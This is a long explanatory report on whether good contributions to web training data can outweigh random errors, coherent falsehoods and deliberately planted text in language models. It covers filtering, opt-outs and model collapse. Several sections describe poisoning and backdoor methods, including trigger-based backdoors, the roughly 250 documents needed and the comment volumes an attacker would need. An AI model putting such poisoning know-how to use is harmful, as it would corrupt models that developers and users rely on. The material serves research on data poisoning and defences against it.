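# Can good contributions to AI training data outweigh noise and deliberate attacks?

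## What it would mean for good text to outweigh bad

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets its abilities from training on a very large body of existing text, called a corpus, most of which comes from public web pages. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can write text that may end up shaping a model. Some people publish to inform. Others publish carelessly or let software do it for them, and a few plant text to make a future model do something its developer does not want. Whether the well-meant text can make up for the rest depends on how developers build a corpus, what kind of bad text it contains, and what "make up for" means.

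### How developers build a corpus

The fullest public record of a modern corpus comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and recipes along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and separated the readable text from the layout code, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or were not in English. About 38.8 billion documents remained. Most of these were copies or near-copies of others, and removing the duplicates left 9.7 billion.

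Next, one small classifier assigned each document to one of 24 topics and another gave it a quality score. The team trained the quality classifier with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones, so the score measures how closely a document resembles the good examples. None of these steps checks a page's claims against the facts, so a well-written false page can score higher than a clumsy true one.

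In the last step, weighting, the team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics and sources, and used their test results to predict which blend would do best on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering. They also repeated the material they rated highly, a form of upsampling. In one example, their scheme drops the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. Developers measure training text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Repetition expanded a collection of mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

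Commercial developers publish much less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including Common Crawl, the company's own web crawler, licensed datasets, conversations from users who allow it, and synthetic text, meaning text that other models wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also mentions deduplication and classification. Neither document gives the proportions.

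### What each stage of training does

Pretraining is the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

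Suppose a corpus contains the words "the bridge opened in" many times, and 70% of the time the next word is 1913 and 30% of the time 1931. If the model gives probability *p* to 1913 and 1 − *p* to 1931, its average penalty is

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. The objective pays for matching the frequencies in the text, and it pays the same whichever year is correct. The analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the same idea: pretraining produces a model that approximates the distribution of its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, notes that models repeat falsehoods common among humans, and takes this to be consistent with an objective that has no built-in preference for truth. A model isn't just a table of frequencies, though. It has to predict sentences that never appeared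 in the corpus, so it depends on patterns, and some errors form patterns while others don't.

Midtraining follows. Developers have used the word loosely, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and with more specialised data. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers put quality ahead of quantity at this stage and raise the share of science, code and reasoning text. They also reduce the size of each adjustment to the model, which helps to consolidate what it has learned. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. More than half of it is synthetic material, such as machine-written mathematics problems and question-and-answer pairs, so ordinary web pages make up a much smaller share than in pretraining.

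Post-training turns the result into an assistant. For Olmo 3 this took 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The developers first train the model on example conversations, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

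### Random errors, coherent falsehoods and backdoors

A random error follows no pattern the model could learn. In one experiment, Krestnikov used a program to replace each name in paragraphs from Wikipedia with a random name of the same type. France might become Peru in one paragraph and Norway in the next, and neither swap helps predict the other. Real-world typing mistakes and garbled scans are much like this.

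A coherent falsehood repeats the same false claim or rule across documents. In a second version of Krestnikov's paragraphs, every "France" becomes "Japan" and every "Paris" becomes "Tokyo", so the altered paragraphs consistently place events from Paris in Tokyo. Popular misconceptions and propaganda campaigns also have this structure.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. In Anthropic's example, the trigger is the word SUDO in angle brackets. The model produces gibberish when the prompt contains the trigger and answers normally otherwise.

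Only some of this material counts as poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an adversary inserting or modifying training samples. This includes backdoors and coherent falsehoods that somebody plants deliberately. It excludes a false claim that someone sincerely believes and posts on a forum, although pretraining treats that post the same as a planted one with identical wording. Unlike a planted falsehood, a backdoor also requires somebody to get its trigger into a prompt after the model is in use.

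### Dilution and correction

There are two easily confused ways to add good text to a corpus that contains bad text. Dilution adds unrelated text, so that the bad text makes up a smaller share of the corpus. Correction adds text that states the truth about the specific claim the bad text gets wrong.

Dorvane, an invented painkiller, damages the liver when taken with alcohol. A corpus of one million pages includes 400 about Dorvane, of which 300 falsely call it safe with alcohol and 100 carry the proper warning. One group of volunteers adds a million excellent pages on history and physics to a copy of this corpus. Another group adds 800 accurate pages about Dorvane to a separate copy.

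| | False pages as a share of the whole corpus | False pages as a share of pages about Dorvane |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 0.03% | 75% |
| With a million good pages on other subjects | 0.015% | 75% |
| With 800 accurate pages about Dorvane | 0.03% | 25% |

Adding the million pages halves the falsehood's share of the corpus but leaves the balance of claims about the drug unchanged. The 800 pages reverse that balance, with almost no effect on the falsehood's share of the corpus. Anyone who discusses the "proportion" of bad text has to specify which column they mean. Correcting a backdoor would require text in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows, and an author who doesn't know the trigger can't set out to write it.

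### Four senses of "outweigh"

People who ask whether good text wins may be asking about the model's overall quality. The usual measure is perplexity, which captures how uncertain a model is about the next token of some ordinary text: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage from bad data as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

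Δ(ε) = *P*<sub>poisoned</sub>(ε) / *P*<sub>clean</sub> − 1,

where ε is the fraction of corrupted training data and *P*<sub>clean</sub> is the perplexity of a matching model whose training data were clean. If perplexity goes from 10 to 10.3, Δ is 0.03. Good text outweighs bad in this sense when Δ stays close to zero.

A narrower test is whether the model gives the true answer on one disputed claim, such as a claim about a drug. A researcher can ask the model directly, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the true and false answers. Overall quality is a poor measure of this, because a few questions about one drug will barely change an average over millions of tokens.

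Or the concern may be the model's general conduct, such as whether it is honest about what it doesn't know, refuses to help with crimes, and leaves alone what its user told it not to touch. These are dispositions rather than facts, and researchers look for them across many situations, preferably ones unlike anything in the training examples.

Finally, researchers test whether a planted backdoor fails by running the same prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the outputs. In Anthropic's tests, the attack counts as a success only if the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. By that definition, a working backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so someone who checks only ordinary performance will not see it.

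Suppose that the Dorvane corpus also contains some pages in which the phrase "amber lantern" comes just before computer code with a security hole. The volunteers add their million pages on history and physics, and the next model is better at predicting clean text of every sort. It could still tell a user that Dorvane is fine with wine, and still write unsafe code when it sees "amber lantern". Adding the 800 accurate pages might then correct the answer about Dorvane but leave the backdoor in place. Or suppose the developer adds thousands of stories about scrupulously honest assistants. The model might become more candid about its doubts in general but keep giving the wrong advice about Dorvane, because nothing in the stories corrects it. In each case, whether the good data "worked" depends on whether that means better prediction of clean text, correct advice about Dorvane, more candor, or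 removal of the backdoor.

### Who is adding the text

An outside author can do little more than write and publish. A small movement of people now does so with models in mind. The essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that people who stay silent are erasing their own facts and values from future models. Gwern would pay to be sure of a place in the training data. A columnist at HeraldNet, a newspaper site, urges readers to teach and persuade the models, and to make what they write free to read. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, advises such authors to write more and to publish where crawlers can easily reach their work. He thinks it also helps if other people discuss the work, because their discussions go into the training set too.

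Scott Alexander is less hopeful in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He argues that if a model takes a weighted average of everything its corpus contains on religion, one essay in favour of atheism is "a drop in the ocean". An essay of 1,500 tokens would be about one four-billionth of the Olmo 3 mix. Alexander also expects the developer's later training to settle sensitive subjects such as religion, whatever the corpus contains.

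An attacker may have no better access than the essayist. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider someone who uses the web as any member of the public would, without access to the developer's code, data or model, and without knowing which pages a crawler will visit. This attacker may want future models to repeat a particular claim or recommendation, or may simply want to make them worse. The method is to post comments automatically on a great many websites that belong to other people. For such a comment the researchers break the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of text ends up in a finished corpus, into factors:

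P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered out, if captured).

Site owners decide whether strangers can post, whoever runs the crawler and text extraction determines what gets captured, and the developer sets the filters. An attacker controls none of these steps directly, but can test the text on publicly available filters beforehand. A well-meaning author faces the same steps, except that someone with their own website needs nobody's permission to post. The attacker differs mostly in being willing to post the same thing everywhere and free to choose the target, while the people who might respond don't know there is anything to respond to.

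Developers are in a different position because they choose the sources, set the filters and decide how many times each document appears. They can also put a text into midtraining or post-training, where it competes with far less other text. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to training data, which developers can do directly. Evidence that a developer improved a model with selected text therefore doesn't show that an essayist could have done the same by publishing it.

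### The argument for optimism

People who hope that good contributions will prevail seldom write out their full argument. It has four premises, and researchers have tested each one.

1. Good text reaches the corpus.
2. What a model learns depends on the relative amounts of good and bad text.
3. Adding good text therefore weakens the influence of the bad.
4. The gain lasts through later training and carries over to new situations.

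Good text can outweigh bad only if it reaches the training corpus, which depends on crawlers and filters. This condition matters most to outside authors, since developers can choose to include a text themselves. After an outside author publishes a page, it still has to get through extraction, deduplication and quality scoring, and then receive enough weight in the training mix to make a difference.

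The premise about relative amounts is Alexander's weighted average in general form, and the bridge with two opening dates is its simplest case. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning relied on a version of it, assuming that the adversary controls some percentage of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note this and test the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. "Relative" could refer to either column of the Dorvane table. Under one reading, decent writing on any subject would help outweigh bad text, while under the other, only writing about the matter in dispute would.

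The third premise inherits that ambiguity through the word "therefore", because dilution and correction both count as adding good text. The premise is also modest, since good text can weaken a falsehood without outweighing it. Adding 100 more accurate pages about Dorvane would reduce the false share from 75% to 60%, but a model that matched those frequencies would still favour the false answer.

The last premise contains two separate claims: that the gain lasts through midtraining and post-training, and that it extends beyond the wording and settings of the added text. If the second holds, a model that learned the right answer about Dorvane and alcohol would also give it when a user asks about a glass of wine with dinner, and a model that learned candour from stories about fictional assistants would be candid with a real user whose program it has just broken.

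## Whether a contribution reaches the training data and leaves a trace

One of the four premises is that good text reaches the corpus. Most of a corpus comes from the web, where anyone can write, but most web pages are left out. The closest thing to a measurement of an outsider's chances of getting text in comes from research on attacks.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could plant text in datasets that developers were using. The methods relied on knowing in advance what a dataset would contain. For example, some datasets were lists of web addresses rather than stored pages, and some of those addresses had lapsed and could be bought. Wikipedia was another predictable source. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker without such knowledge could plant text by posting comments on ordinary websites.

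### How many web comments get through

They estimated each factor in their inclusion formula separately. A scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot found comments on 3.4% of them. The researchers then replaced the comments in their own copies of such pages with planted ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live sites. A standard text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed Olmo 3's general rules, 40.4% of those passed its English-language rules, and 47.1% of those passed its quality filter. That makes 5.5% for the filters as a whole, and

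0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments, each with about a 4% chance of being included. The formula gives a higher figure of 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages, because it assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments.

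The estimate also overstates the attacker's reach in other ways. The 3.4% counts all pages that display comments, including those where a stranger can't leave one. In a separate count of pages with comment software, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account. Some sites also have defences against automated posting that don't show in the page's code. The filters come from a single open project, so a commercial developer's could be stricter or looser. Developers could block most of this route by removing comments before they extract the text, which is one of the remedies the researchers propose.

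The wording of a comment made little difference. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. This makes sense because the filters score whole pages, so whether a forty-word comment under a long article survives depends mostly on the article. One page passed with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, scoring about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

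Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they don't work as a way into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose content isn't part of the host page's text. The little text they could extract was leftover code and automatic suggestions from Google, none of it written by an advertiser.

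### An author with a site of their own

People who publish on their own site can be certain that their text will appear there, but much less certain that a crawler will ever visit. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) compared Common Crawl's records with the national domain registers of five countries. Common Crawl listed between 13% of registered domains in Germany and 31% in Poland. These figures are too pessimistic for a real author because many registered domains have no working website. A better estimate comes from a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, of which 7,787 responded and 2,254 were on Common Crawl's list. The list therefore included at most 29% of the working sites.

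Extraction should be a smaller obstacle than it is for comments, since extractors try to keep a page's main text and discard what surrounds it. A rough estimate can treat it as certain. Then come the filters. Olmo 3's rules kept 15.4% of crawled documents, and its example weighting scheme dropped the worst 40% of what was left. For an average page on an average site, that gives

1 × 0.29 × 0.154 × 0.6 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%.

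A carefully written English article is more likely than an average page to pass the filtering rules, which mostly target spam, fragments and text in other languages. If it is certain to pass, its chance of reaching the corpus rises to 0.29 × 0.6, or about 17%. These estimates are rough because they combine Slovak crawl coverage with an American project's filters. By these estimates, a good-faith author has similar or somewhat better odds per text than an attacker, whose posted comments each have a 4% chance, but the attacker makes up the difference by posting thousands of texts. To get 250 pages into the corpus, the good-faith author would have to write between roughly 1,400 and 9,300.

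The author's pages also all depend on the crawler finding one site, whereas the attacker's comments are spread over thousands of unrelated sites. Goedecke's advice to publish where crawlers can easily reach the work therefore addresses the largest loss that an author can reduce. On a site that Common Crawl already visits, the same estimate rises to between 9% and 60%. Keeping a page online for years also helps, because Olmo 3 drew on 104 snapshots, which gives the page several chances to be included.

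Some authors have shut crawlers out without knowing it, a small risk for most but worth checking. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in its robots.txt file, but many owners never see this file because their shop software or hosting company writes it. Lawenda found that the share of listed sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Vendors' default settings accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but no more than 20% in the other three countries. When a vendor opts its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites stay opted out, whereas at most 2.1% opt out when owners have to switch the setting on themselves.

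### What filters and weighting do to good text

Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, filter pages for quality by how closely they resemble a chosen set of good examples, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). With Olmo 3's examples, a clear explainer on liver damage will probably do well, but a terse table of drug interactions may do badly even if every entry is correct.

Other recent corpora have their own filters. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, but not for accuracy. It removes any page that falls below the threshold on even one score, which cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) started from 245 billion raw pages and set different rules for different subjects. General English and science pages had to reach a minimum quality score, but mathematics pages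 did not have to pass a quality classifier, so a page's chance of being included depends partly on its subject.

The share of text that survives filtering also varies widely. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the open dataset DCLM-Baseline retains 2.1% of the text in its original pool. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, kept 731 million of 1.7 billion pages (43%) after its rule-based filters, before it removed low-quality pages and duplicates. Its developers also tried scoring pages with a classifier first and exempting the good ones from the rules, but this saved only 0.4% more documents in a test collection. The rules therefore seem to discard few pages that the classifier would rate highly, which supports the more hopeful end of the estimate for a careful author.

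Deduplication reduces the benefit of copying good text. If 200 hospitals post the same official warning about Dorvane, word for word, a corpus built like Olmo 3's will keep about one copy, whereas it would keep all 200 if 200 doctors each wrote their own. Deduplication also limits an attacker who publishes one page in many places, but it didn't affect the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' tests, which were on otherwise different pages. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they delete the copies so that they can later repeat pages according to the classifier's score.

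Developers favour some sources, though not always the ones an outsider would guess. The Olmo 3 team repeated scientific preprints in its pretraining mix, which raised their total from 21.4 billion tokens to 50.8 billion. It cut Wikipedia and Wikibooks from 3.69 billion tokens in the pool to 2.51 billion in the mix. But questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages make up 3% of the midtraining mix, about 75 times the share that Wikipedia and Wikibooks have in pretraining. Another 5.9% is multiple-choice questions that a model made from discussions on academic sections of Reddit. A good answer in a forum that developers favour can thus get much more weight than the same words on a personal site.

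Wikipedia edits can take years to reach a model. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its pretraining copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so it includes no corrections or vandalism from 2024.

Developers can have one model paraphrase web text before training another on it, which removes some of what people contributed. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o mini rephrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for strings of random characters and 1.0% for an unnatural verbatim repetition of instructions. When the planted text paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against crude backdoors and much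 less against fluent falsehoods. True claims probably survive about as often as the false ones in this test, since the paraphrasing model wasn't told to check anything. If so, rewriting would remove around a third of the accurate claims that people add in comments. A claim that is the main point of its page should survive more often.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Many of the people best placed to supply accurate text don't want developers to have it. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. They block Common Crawl's most often, at 75% according to Search Engine Journal's coverage of the same study. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, tracks a wider set of sites, and its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 41.3%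 of them block Common Crawl's crawler.

Most unreliable sites don't block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared about 3,300 reputable news sites with 672 misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023. Popularity didn't explain the gap, which also appeared among less popular sites.

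In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Obeying these rules nearly doubles the weight of misinformation sites relative to reputable ones, counting by site. If the pages about Dorvane followed the same pattern, the 100 accurate ones would shrink to 52 and the 300 false ones to 291. The false share would rise from 75% to 85% even if no one wrote any new pages.

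In practice the shift is probably smaller. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training sets, and they found that misinformation sites sometimes block crawlers in ways other than robots.txt. About a quarter of each group refused requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's crawler. Deck (2026) points out in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that robots.txt is only a request, and some companies have ignored it. Other companies pay for access. The *Journal* now blocks every bot that isn't on an approved list, but the list has more than 60 entries, including three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the paper's parent company. Developers who obey robots.txt and can't afford a licence are the most likely to lose this text.

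In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how the loss affects a model. Common Crawl respects a site's rules at the time of the crawl, so its archive still holds older pages from publishers who have since opted out. The researchers took an educational web corpus drawn from that archive and removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8% of its tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied the same rule to data going back to 2013, and reports the same loss for English and about half as much for other languages. In Fan and colleagues' corpus, the share of news and science fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Much of the blocked material survived in copies elsewhere. The proportion of documents that shared a 50-word run with the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

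They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on each version of the corpus. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because models this small were close to guessing on some of the tests. One scored 20.8% on a test with five options per question, which left little room for a lower score. The model without the blocked sites did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to fool language models. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles help with the false statements. In a separate experiment, putting blocked medical pages back late in training noticeably improved medical knowledge.

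Losing 8% of the text to opt-outs hardly affects common knowledge, which appears on thousands of sites, but a narrow fact may appear on only two or three. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of niche factual questions, dropped every question whose reference page belonged to a publisher that had restricted AI use, removing 809 of 2,664 questions (30.4%). Some of those answers are surely available elsewhere, but the figure suggests that opt-outs remove a much larger share of obscure facts than of the corpus as a whole.

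The blocking may spread. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have pledged to support a single robots.txt signal against AI training, so publishers would no longer need to name every crawler. Publishers have good reasons to use the signal, such as wanting to be paid. But when a reputable site uses it, developers who comply will have less of that site's reporting in their training data, and a larger share of their data on the same subjects will come from sites that still allow crawlers.

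### What remains after training

Inclusion matters only if the model learns something from the text. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Olmo 3's web data with a small amount of planted text mixed in. The planted text favoured one of two competing names, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each of three pairs, the researchers wrote 60 questions with favourable answers, used 40 in training and tested the model on the other 20. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer with the favoured name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%, whether tested before or after later tuning.

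Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each model instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations. None of these conversations contained planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score at 0.001% and 0.1%, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
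|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, one planted token in 100,000 shifted the largest model by 11.2 points. At that dose, larger models shifted more, while at the highest dose the shift was around 20 points for all model sizes. Tuning removed most of the shift, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

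The growth at the lowest dose may not be due to model size itself. Models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant many more planted tokens for larger models. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw slightly under 300,000 planted tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Three other pairs of runs also had similar amounts of planted text but a tenfold difference in its share. In two of them the shifts are within two points of each other, and in the third they are 16.0 and 11.2. The shift seems to depend more on the number of planted tokens than on their proportion, which fits poorly with the premise that relative amounts decide what a model learns. However, the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

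An attacker would have to post many more comments if the effect depends on their proportion of the training data rather than their number. The lowest dose in the 1.3-billion run was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. If each comment has a 4% chance of being included, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 to reach that dose. Matching it as a proportion of the full Olmo 3 mix would take about 1.2 million included comments, which means posting about 30 million.

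A single essay is in a much weaker position than either. The planted text in these runs came from 40 short exchanges per pair of names, so the largest model saw each exchange roughly 260 times even at the lowest dose. Some of the text was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and some as plain prose without labels. At the highest dose, both formats shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points before tuning. After tuning, 2.6 points of the shift remained for the conversational text and nothing measurable for the plain prose. Part of the drop for prose may come from the test, which used a chat format after tuning, unlike the prose the model had learned from. But an essayist also writes plain prose, and the experiment gives no reason to think that an honest recommendation of Renault would have survived tuning any better.

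## Random errors, and errors that compound from model to model

Diluting bad text with clean text is most likely to work when the bad text is uncoordinated and the only concern is the model's overall quality. Random errors contain no pattern for a model to learn, so more clean text should outweigh them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how much quality a model loses as the share of bad text in its training data grows. Their results give a rough idea of how much quality adding clean text would recover.

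### How damage grows with the share of bad text

They trained models in pairs that shared the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule, and inserted corrupted sequences at random points in the data of one model in each pair. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The researchers then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text that neither had seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty per token, so a 0.03 rise in that penalty raises perplexity by about 3%.

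The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>,

where ε is the bad share of the training tokens and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. The exponent *a* determines how much dilution helps. Suppose that 2% bad text raises perplexity by 4%, and that a developer halves the bad share by adding clean text. If *a* is 2, the rise drops to 1%. If *a* is 0.5, it only drops to 2.8%.

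| Exponent *a* | Damage removed by halving the bad share | Corpus growth needed to remove 90% of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 65% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 75% | 3.2 times |

Dilution helps in every row, but halving the bad share by adding clean text means doubling the corpus, which for the Olmo 3 mix would take another 5.93 trillion tokens. Filtering out half of the bad text would reduce its share by nearly as much. Outside authors can't add or filter text on that scale.

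The fitted exponent *a* changed with model size and training time. It started near 1 in all the models, then fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, where dilution would have no effect, and rose in the larger ones. After each model had trained on a standard budget for its size, both *a* and *C* were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage when bad text is plentiful, while a higher *a* means that damage falls faster as the share of bad text falls. If the trend continues past 1.3 billion parameters, dilution should work better in the much larger models that people use, but this extrapolation is tentative.

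The table is a rough guide for two reasons. First, Halder and colleagues compared runs of equal length, but a developer who doubles the corpus will usually train for longer, and both constants change during training. Second, their corrupted text is unlike ordinary mistakes. Each sequence imitates a chat in which the user's message contains the same odd character ten times and the reply is either random characters or a passage of French. A model can learn that nonsense follows that character and keep the nonsense separate from everything else it learns. Typing errors scattered through ordinary sentences have no such marker, so they may do more harm per token.

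### Why the exponent is not simply 2

Suppose a program estimates a quantity by averaging its data. Clean measurements average 10 and corrupted ones average 20. If 10% of the data is corrupted, the estimate is 11 and the squared error is 1. If 5% is corrupted, the estimate is 10.5 and the squared error is 0.25. Halving the share of corrupted data halves the shift in the estimate, which cuts the squared error by 75%.

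Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any sufficiently smooth problem. The training loss on a mixture is

*L*<sub>ε</sub> = (1 − ε)*L*<sub>clean</sub> + ε*L*<sub>bad</sub>.

A small amount of bad data moves the best parameters away from those that minimise the clean loss, by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of that distance, so *a* is 2. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope there, which adds a term proportional to ε and can bring the exponent close to 1. Smooth problems can't produce a true fractional power, however, so the researchers looked for something that isn't smooth.

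Their candidate explanation for fractional exponents is heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the harm from corrupted examples by capping the influence of any single example, but it then learns less from the rare good ones. As bad data becomes scarcer, the best cap rises, and this changing trade-off between losing information and admitting corruption gives fractional exponents.

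The researchers worked this out exactly for a simplified regression problem in which each example is informative about only one of many separate quantities. The result depends on *q*, which describes the tail of the data, with lower values meaning more extreme examples. When every quantity has plenty of examples, the clean data outweighs the bad data for all of them, and the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. When each quantity has only a few examples, most quantities receive no bad data, but those that receive even one bad example have too little clean data to outweigh it. The exponent is then *q*/(*q* + 2). For *q* = 2, the two exponents are 1 and 0.5, so halving the bad share removes half of the damage in the first case and 29% in the second. In simulations, the exponent moved from the first value to the second as data became scarcer. Except with very extreme tails, dilution works less well when there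 are only a few examples of each quantity.

It is less clear that this explains the results for language models. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the cap, because some features of the data take much longer to learn than others, but they call this link a modelling hypothesis. For any fixed training time, their formula for language models contains terms in ε and ε², which can produce a slope between 1 and 2 but not one below 1. They get other exponents by letting the training time vary with ε, but the experiments held it fixed, so the falling exponents in the smaller models still need another explanation.

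### When models learn from earlier models

Errors can also pass from one model to the next, because people publish what models write and later models train on it. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, where they trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before.

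When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 10,000 describes a particular disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 pages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens and nobody kept the original pages, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

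Keeping the original data matters a great deal. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this with models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. A fresh model then trained either on that collection alone or on that collection plus all the earlier data, including the original stories.

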